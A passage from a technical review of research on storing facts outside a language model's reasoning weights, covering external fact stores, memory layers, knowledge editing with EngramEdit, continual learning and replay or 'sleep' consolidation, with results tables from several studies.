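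The depth of the table affects even simple recall. Li's models recalled facts perfectly when they were stored in the later of the two tables, but only about a quarter of the time when the same facts were stored in the earlier one. Li attributes this to the layers above an early table, which rework whatever it adds. A later table has more influence on the answer but leaves fewer layers for reasoning about the fact.

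A looped transformer avoids part of this problem by running the same layers several times, which makes every stored fact available again on each pass. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compared models with 1 to 40 million parameters that ran their layers either once or four times. Both stored about 2 bits of facts per parameter, but the looped models did better at a task that required manipulating stored knowledge. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites an experiment in which following longer chains of facts required more passes.

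Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a looped model scored within about a point of an ordinary model 2.7 times its size on maths and reading comprehension, when both used the same computation per answer. The larger model did better on knowledge and common sense. The number of weights seems to limit how much a model can store, while extra passes through those weights help it use what it has stored. A developer can therefore improve either storage or use without the other, even though both depend on the same weights.

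A simpler solution is for the model to write out its steps. Once it has written "Patel", the next lookup can use the name. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that step-by-step reasoning let a model use edited table entries in multi-step questions. Text from a retrieval store has the same advantage, because it enters the context and passes through every layer. Depth is therefore a bigger problem for tables inside the network than for stores that return text, and it matters less for models that reason in writing.

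### Small models with outside knowledge

Even a model that reasons very well has limited room for facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates that a model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a billion-parameter model could hold 250 to 500 megabytes of facts. It also cites an estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters.

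Small models can nevertheless become good at school maths. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used only 40 billion different tokens of instructions and answers to train a billion-parameter model that reuses its layers. It scored 84.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 75.1 for an ordinary transformer trained the same way with the same amount of computation. It also scored higher on the exam questions in MMLU, 60.7 against 53.2, so the gain wasn't limited to maths. Those questions test knowledge and reasoning together, which makes it hard to tell which of them improved. Wang and colleagues have not connected the model to a separate store of facts.

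In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did test small models with an outside store. As with the limited-memory model described earlier, they marked factual phrases in the training text and excluded them from the loss. Where a fact belongs in the text, the model produces a special marker instead of writing out a database query. A program uses the model's internal vector at that marker to search about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, then inserts the closest match.

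The table gives percentage scores for models with 360 million parameters, all trained on Wikipedia. T-REx tests whether a model can complete factual statements.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.5 | 16.2 | 46.3 |
| With the outside store | 31.4 | 46.5 | 47.4 |
| Same model, store switched off | 6.0 | 13.5 | 27.4 |

The store greatly improved question answering, while scores on general tests of language understanding stayed about the same. Scores on TriviaQA and PopQA dropped sharply without the store, but this is weak evidence that facts left the weights, because the ordinary model knew few of the answers either. On T-REx, which is more informative, the model without the store completed far fewer statements than the ordinary model, but still more than half as many. Some of those may have been good guesses, and others may have come from facts that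 the marking process missed.

Feldman and colleagues also looked at why a version trained on more text got PopQA questions wrong. Most errors came from retrieving the wrong entry, and the model rarely misused a fact it had retrieved. But these questions require little reasoning, and the researchers did not test harder problems. Their results show that a small model can handle language normally without memorising many facts. It is still unknown whether a much stronger model could do difficult science in the same way.

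### Which knowledge can move

Apple's *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* gives the clearest evidence about rare facts. It compares memory blocks fetched for each question with a generic block of the same size used for any question. On tests that needed specific knowledge, the 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 54.9 per cent with fetched blocks and 51.3 per cent with the generic block. On tests that mostly needed common knowledge and reading, the scores were nearly the same, at 64.5 and 64.4 per cent.

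The largest gains were for atomic numbers. On the elements that appeared least often in the training text, accuracy was 17 per cent for an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model and 83 per cent for one with the memory. In a smaller model, blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the memory bank cut accuracy across all elements from 70 to 20 per cent. Facts like these are easy to move into the memory because each belongs to a particular subject and is seldom useful for other subjects.

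A model uses common knowledge, such as the meaning of "born" or the fact that a person has only one birthplace, to understand a wide range of texts. This knowledge is factual, but removing it would damage the model's ability to understand questions. Ordinary training also tends to keep it in the shared weights, as NULLs did with facts that appeared in several articles. It is therefore easier to separate rare knowledge from common knowledge in a network than to separate facts from reasoning.

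Facts and reasoning are even harder to separate in expert work. A doctor has to suspect a disease before looking it up, and a model that knew nothing about the disease might never search for it. To use an outside store well, a model needs enough knowledge in its own weights to work out what to look up.

Some skills can still be stored outside the weights if they are written down. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a store of reasoning procedures that a model can retrieve while solving a problem. An 8-billion-parameter model did better on competition maths and coding with this store, even though it had probably trained on similar material. However, the results were mixed overall. Written procedures can supplement a skill, but the model still has to recognise when one applies and carry it out.

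A developer might therefore be able to move the names of viral strains and the details of individual genes into a separate store and still have a capable general model. Knowledge of why an experiment failed and what to try next would be much harder to move, because it combines those details with general biology and practical judgement. This knowledge may also be the most dangerous, and none of these experiments has separated it from the ability to reason.

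## Does a separate region protect old knowledge from new learning?

A model's facts go out of date, however well it separates them from reasoning, and teaching it new ones by ordinary training damages some of what it already knows. One remedy, inspired by the hippocampus, is to store new material in a part of the network that old knowledge doesn't use. In language models this has worked well for a few thousand facts at a time, as long as the rest of the network stays fixed. Keeping old facts usable is harder when the rest of the network has to learn too.

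### What freezing guarantees

New learning cannot overwrite frozen weights. But a network uses its weights in combination, so changes to other weights can stop it from retrieving a fact even when the weights that store the fact stay frozen.

The matrix memory from the first section shows how. With perpendicular keys, (0.6, 0.8) for Marie Curie and (0.8, −0.6) for Pierre, the matrix W has top row (3, −1) and bottom row (2, 1), and it returns both birthplaces exactly. Suppose W is frozen, but an earlier layer that turns names into keys is still learning. If that layer comes to rotate every key a quarter turn anticlockwise, the results are:

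| Name | New key | W now returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pierre Curie | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 2), which is Warsaw |
| Marie Curie | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−3, −1), the opposite of Paris |

Both answers are wrong, yet W still holds both facts, so rotating the keys back would correct the answers. If the earlier layer could only rotate keys, training on Marie's birthplace alone would also restore Pierre's, because only one rotation gives the right answer for Marie. If the facts had been overwritten in W, relearning one would not restore the other.

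Early work on continual learning mostly tried to protect the weights themselves. Progressive networks (2016) added a new set of weights for each task and froze the old ones, while PackNet (2018) pruned the network after each task and gave the freed weights to the next. Elastic weight consolidation (2017) lets every weight move but adds a penalty to the loss, which Han (2026), in *EVAF*, writes as

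λ × F × ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ is the weights' old values, F estimates how much the old task depends on them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### Facts that become unreadable

In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to stored knowledge when only one kind of weight can change. They first trained a 25-million-parameter transformer to memorise about 196,000 sequences of random tokens and to carry out breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so the researchers could measure in bits how much the model had memorised. They then taught it depth-first search, which follows each path as far as it goes before turning back.

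The experiment treated the attention-layer weights as two groups. The query and key weights determine which tokens a head attends to, and the value and output weights determine what information it passes on. The last column of the table shows the results of repeating the experiment with 1 per cent of the old sequences mixed into the new training data.

| Weights that could change | Accuracy on the new skill | Old memory kept | Old memory kept with 1% replay |
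|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | about 91% | 54% | 80% |
| Value and output | about 91% | 19% | 76% |
| MLP | 90.5% | 28% | 56% |

When only the value and output weights could change, the model lost four-fifths of its memorised material, although every MLP weight stayed the same. Replaying one sequence in a hundred prevented most of that loss. The replayed sequences contained no information about the others, so most of the others' content must have survived, and replay must have kept it readable. Replay helped less when the MLP weights could change, as we would expect if new learning was overwriting the content itself.

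To check where the content was stored, Peng and colleagues took models that had only memorised sequences, reset one group of weights to random values, retrained the whole model on a tenth of the sequences, and tested it on the rest. When there was little to memorise, the model recovered 42 per cent of the remaining material after its query and key weights were reset and 35 per cent after its value and output weights were reset, but none after its MLP weights were reset. The MLP layers were therefore the main store, and attention provided access to it. That access was much harder to restore when there was more to memorise, with recovery after an attention reset falling to a few per cent or less.

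The weights that learn a new task best are not always the safest to change. A group of weights learns a task well if it suits the computation the task mainly requires, but changing those weights can also damage old knowledge that relies on them, even if they only help to read it.

The pattern was similar in Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary pretrained model. When it learned to predict the output of computer programs by changing only its query and key weights, it still answered 67 per cent of the factual questions it had previously got right. The figure was 33 per cent for the value and output weights, 7 per cent for the MLP weights and 5 per cent when all the weights could change. The model also learned the new skill at least as well with the query and key weights as in the other cases. But when learning new facts, it memorised only 1 per cent of the answers by changing those weights, compared with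 92 per cent by changing the MLP weights.

A developer who wants to teach a skill without losing facts should probably train the query and key weights. New facts belong in the MLP layers, but storing them there can damage skills. When the small transformer, whose memory was already full, memorised new sequences using only its MLP weights, it could no longer complete any breadth-first search correctly, although it still predicted about half of the steps. After learning facts in its MLP layers, Qwen kept most of its performance on two of three skills but became worse at the third, following a passage that contradicted what it had memorised.

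### Choosing which layers to update

Fernandez, Bisk and Strubell (2024), in *Gradient Localization Improves Lifelong Pretraining of Language Models*, chose layers by measuring gradients instead of by type. They trained GPT-2 models on Wikipedia as it stood in January 2019, then on later edits. For each attention and MLP layer, they computed

relative gradient = size of the gradient for changed facts ÷ size of the gradient for ordinary text.

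A changed fact might be the office that Joe Biden holds. The gradients for the names and phrases the researchers tested were 4 to 15 times larger than those for ordinary text, especially in the early and middle layers. They froze every layer whose relative gradient was below average and trained the rest. The table gives the 110-million-parameter model's perplexities (lower is better) after training on the 2020 edits. "Replay" means mixing in unedited articles.

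| Training | Familiar subjects | New subjects | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on the 2020 edits | 55.3 | 62.6 | 80.5 |
| All layers | 64.1 | 72.4 | 83.4 |
| Selected layers | 57.8 | 65.1 | 74.6 |
| All layers, with replay | 54.1 | 61.5 | 82.2 |
| Selected layers, with replay | 53.5 | 61.5 | 76.4 |

Ordinary training on the edits made the model worse at everything, including subjects that were new that year. Freezing the less relevant layers prevented nearly three-quarters of the damage to familiar subjects and helped the model learn changed facts. Replay protected familiar subjects better than freezing did, and combining the two gave good results on every measure.

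In a model with 770 million parameters, however, freezing prevented only about a sixth of the damage to familiar subjects. This isn't very surprising, because the method finds layers that respond to new facts but doesn't check whether old facts depend on the same layers. A layer is also a very large unit, and most of its weights serve many facts.

### Updating a few memory slots

Memory layers, which look up a few slots in a large pool, allow a much finer choice of which parameters to update. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one MLP layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a pool of a million slots. They taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA one at a time, filling each training batch with different wordings of a single fact.

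A separate memory did not protect old knowledge by itself. When the researchers updated every slot that a batch used, the model still forgot a lot, because some of those slots serve grammar or general knowledge. They therefore looked for slots that the new fact used often and other text used rarely. The score for slot i is

(uses of slot i in this batch ÷ uses of all slots) × log((N + 1) ÷ (nᵢ + 1)),

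where N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary web text, here 1,000, and nᵢ is how many of them use slot i. Search engines use the same formula, called TF-IDF, to find the words that distinguish one document from others.

Suppose two slots each account for 1 per cent of a batch's lookups. If 999 of the 1,000 ordinary batches use one slot and 9 use the other, their scores are about 0.00001 and 0.046. The rarely used slot scores about 4,600 times higher, so training stores the fact there. For each batch, Lin and colleagues updated the values in the 500 highest-scoring slots and froze everything else. The weights that find and read the slots therefore cannot change, so old facts cannot become unreadable in the way Peng and colleagues describe.

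"Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" measured forgetting by testing the model on Natural Questions, which it was not being trained to answer. The model's score fell by 11 per cent when only selected memory slots were trained, compared with 71 per cent for LoRA and 89 per cent for training all the weights. It learned about the same number of new facts with each method. Choosing slots only by how often the batch used them, without considering how often ordinary text used them, caused more forgetting.

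The comparison with LoRA somewhat overstates the memory method's advantage, because the memory method used plain gradient descent while the other two methods used AdamW. When LoRA also used plain gradient descent, it lost only about a third of its score on Natural Questions, but it learned less, scoring 0.58 on the new facts compared with over 0.7 for the memory method. Lin and colleagues report that the memory method also forgot less when all three methods used AdamW.

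A single fact still occupied many slots. Different wordings of a fact and the question about it typically shared 100 to 500 slots, though updating far fewer was often enough. For the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*, they shared 169 slots, and the model answered correctly after 25 were updated.

A developer can also add memory layers to a finished model. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced three MLP layers in Qwen-2.5-0.5B with memory layers, then trained the new layers on general instructions to repair the damage caused by the replacement. When the model then learned new facts, updating a few memory slots preserved its mathematical ability better than updating all the weights did. But replacing the MLP layers discards whatever they stored, which works against the goal of protecting old knowledge. The best rule for choosing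 which slots to update depended on the data. The original formula retained more when the model trained on TriviaQA, while a rule based on how surprising a slot's use was worked better on another set of questions.

### Editing thousands of facts in a phrase table

Each entry in an Engram-style table belongs to a phrase and can serve several facts, so changing it for one fact may disturb others. One fact also involves several entries. For example, when the model reaches the surname in "The birthplace of Marie Curie", it looks up a different three-token phrase than it does in "Where was Marie Curie born?"

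EngramEdit, by Cai and colleagues, deals with both problems:

1. The model writes four other wordings of the fact.
2. The program searches for a vector δ that makes the model give the new answer in all five wordings when added to the table's output at the last token of the subject's name.
3. It lists every phrase of two, three or four tokens that the wordings look up at that point.
4. It calculates one change u for each phrase, so that the changes for the phrases in any wording add up to roughly δ.

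The last step covers a whole batch of facts at once and minimises

Σ ‖(sum of u over the phrases in the wording) − δ‖² over all wordings + Σ λ‖u‖² over all phrases.

The penalty λ is larger for short phrases and common ones, because unrelated text is more likely to use them.

If one wording has three phrases that are too rare to appear in the researchers' word counts, their settings give a λ of 0.41 for the two-token phrase, 0.11 for the three-token phrase and 0.06 for the four-token phrase. The changes are then about 8, 31 and 57 per cent of δ, respectively, leaving about 3 per cent of the target unmet. If all five wordings share only the two-token phrase, its change rises to about 31 per cent of δ, because changing it now helps five wordings instead of one.

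Cai and colleagues tested this on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a mixture of experts with 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in its phrase table. They made 2,000 false edits from the CounterFact dataset, such as changing the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They checked whether the model preferred the new answers, and whether it still preferred the correct answers for related facts they hadn't edited, such as French as Montesquieu's native language. The figures are percentages of successful answers.

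| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |
| Training table entries used at the subject's last token | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| Training table entries used at any token | 93.9 | 40.7 | 66.6 |
| MoEEdit, which edits the experts in one layer | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Training the experts in one layer | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |

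Simply training the entries at the subject's last token protected unrelated facts as well as EngramEdit did. The protection seems to come mainly from changing a small number of specific entries, as it did with memory slots. EngramEdit's advantage was on rephrased prompts, and much of it came from the extra wordings it trained on. When simple training of the same entries also used those wordings, it reached 90.7 per cent on rephrased prompts.

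After the edits, the model got wrong 3.2 per cent of the unrelated questions it had previously answered correctly. In 92 per cent of these cases, it had looked up at least one edited entry, usually one edited for a different fact. When it looked up no edited entries, its answers almost never changed.

On ZsRE, another set of facts, EngramEdit again made the edits successfully, but the model then got about an eighth of the unrelated questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. With MoEEdit, which changes the experts, that figure was only about 6 per cent. Putting new facts in the table therefore does not always protect old ones better than carefully editing the shared weights.

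The edits did not steadily weaken one another as more were added. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, the model kept over 96 per cent of its average score on six general tests, though it got noticeably worse at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Only 9 per cent of the edited facts shared a changed phrase with another edited fact, but that 9 per cent included 48 of the 49 facts whose edits failed even on the original prompt. A larger set of edits would probably contain more such conflicts, and 5,000 facts is a tiny fraction of what a model learns in training.

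### Storage, addressing and connection

EngramEdit protects the original table partly by not writing to it. It stores each change as a separate vector under the exact phrase and adds the vector when that phrase appears, so two phrases that share a table row don't interfere. However, the store grows with every edit. Making 2,000 edits required 9,253 vectors and making 5,000 required 22,778, or about 4.6 per fact. At that rate, a million facts would require over 4 million vectors.

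The old answers also remain in the model. When Cai and colleagues switched off the vectors for a fact, 5,228 of 5,850 successful prompts no longer favoured the new answer. Keeping the old answers is useful for undoing a mistaken update, but it makes the method unsuitable for removing dangerous knowledge.

Growing storage is a problem for other kinds of separate memory too. Dorovatas and colleagues warn that a memory made of slots may grow without limit or require compression that discards important information. Lin and colleagues avoid growth by reusing a fixed pool of slots, but such a pool must eventually run short of slots that aren't needed for other knowledge.

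A protected fact is also of little use if the model doesn't look it up when asked about it. For about 2 per cent of the rephrased prompts in the CounterFact test, the model looked up none of the entries edited for the fact, and these prompts accounted for half of the failures on rephrased prompts. Going from four extra wordings to eight helped very little.

Connecting new facts with other knowledge is harder still. Cai and colleagues edited facts in LongCat and asked questions that combined two, three or four facts. In one example, the edits make Fernando Santos a British citizen and give the United Kingdom a new head of state, and the model has to name the head of state of Santos's country of citizenship. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it correctly answered 37 per cent of two-fact questions, 20 per cent of three-fact questions and 15 per cent of four-fact questions. When it had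 to answer directly, the figures were 10, 3 and 5 per cent. These scores were mostly higher than those of the other editing methods, but low for a model that recalls single edited facts almost perfectly.

Isolating a new fact prevents unwanted changes to related facts, but it also prevents useful changes. If a company moves its headquarters to Paris from another country, the model may give the new city correctly but still answer questions about the company's staff using the old country's laws.

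### Moving knowledge into the slow store

In the theory of complementary learning systems, the brain avoids this problem by replaying new memories until the cortex has absorbed them. Sparse memory fine-tuning and EngramEdit have no such stage, so a new fact stays where the program first put it. Other recent systems have one, often called sleep, but they differ in what they move and where they move it.

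In *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, Mouchon (2026) built an image classifier with a fast store of examples and a slow linear classifier, both on top of a frozen vision network. The system learned 1,000 kinds of image in 50 groups of 20, training the slow classifier on stored examples after each group. The table gives its final accuracy on the five oldest groups with each of two vision networks.

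| Training of the slow classifier | DINOv2 | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| New group only | 65.8% | 25.9% |
| Replay of all groups so far | 83.5% | 77.2% |
| All groups learned together | 84.4% | 78.5% |

Replay recovered nearly everything that training in sequence had lost. But when the system replayed only the last five groups, accuracy on the oldest groups fell to 41.2 per cent with DINOv2 and to zero with I-JEPA, worse than with no replay. The slow store therefore protected old knowledge only while the system kept some examples of everything it had learned. Three examples per class were enough to reach 78.8 per cent with DINOv2. These figures come from single runs.

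Mouchon also added a fast store for new facts to a language model that can read images. After a sleep phase emptied that store, the system recalled 99.2 per cent of 50 facts, but it did so from a second external store, which supplies them to the model as text. The model's own weights never changed, so the test provides little evidence about whether a network can absorb new facts safely.

Han moved information into the trainable weights of a LoRA adapter, not those of the original model. A gate selects text that is both surprising to the model and emotionally charged, and the program trains the adapter on it along with some older text. In the main run on each of four models, all 22 updates made the selected text less surprising to the model. But Han mainly wanted to know whether experience shapes a model's persona, and retrieval was better for exact details. In GPT-2, the share of responses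 showing signs of the intended persona rose from 1 to 54 per cent, but the result varied so much between four runs that it was not statistically significant. Settings that worked for small models caused severe forgetting in larger ones.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model closest to the brain theory. The model has a chain of MLP blocks that are updated at different rates. During sleep, it activates new parameters in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what a faster block has learned. It then generates practice material to rehearse the new knowledge. Behrouz and colleagues report that sleep helps with learning facts and with continual learning. The older slow parameters are safe because the new knowledge goes into fresh ones, much as in progressive networks, so this design also has to keep finding room for new parameters.

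*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) describes a different kind of sleep. Before a model clears the text it has been reading from its context, it makes several extra passes to compress that text into fast weights, which change as it reads. In artificial tasks, longer sleep helped the model answer questions about the cleared text. But this moves knowledge from one kind of short-term memory to another and doesn't change the permanent weights.

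Dorovatas and colleagues propose a system that would also replay stored memories into its core model, but they consider combining these parts at scale largely an open challenge. The replay would have to include old material as well as new. The 1 per cent replay in Peng and colleagues' experiment suggests that a small sample may be enough to keep old facts readable. However, replay was much less effective when the MLP layers were changing, and a language model would most need to change those layers to absorb new facts.
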